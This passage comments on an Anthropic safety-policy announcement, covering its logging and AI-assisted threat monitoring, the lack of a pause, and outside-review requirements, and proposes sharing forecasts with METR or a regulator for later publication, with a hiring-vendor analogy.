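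It is also unclear how much the announcement requires of Anthropic. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats, but not a pause. The company says it cannot commit on its own to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Its policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If only future models are expected to cross it, this requirement may not apply yet, although the plans for this stage also mention an outside review.

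Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to check without helping its rivals much. It could give them to METR or a regulator when it makes a decision and allow their publication a year later, when most of the technical details would be out of date. Readers could then compare the forecasts with what happened. A hiring vendor could do the same with the error rate it predicts before a customer starts using its screener, and would have to wait only a few months for the result.
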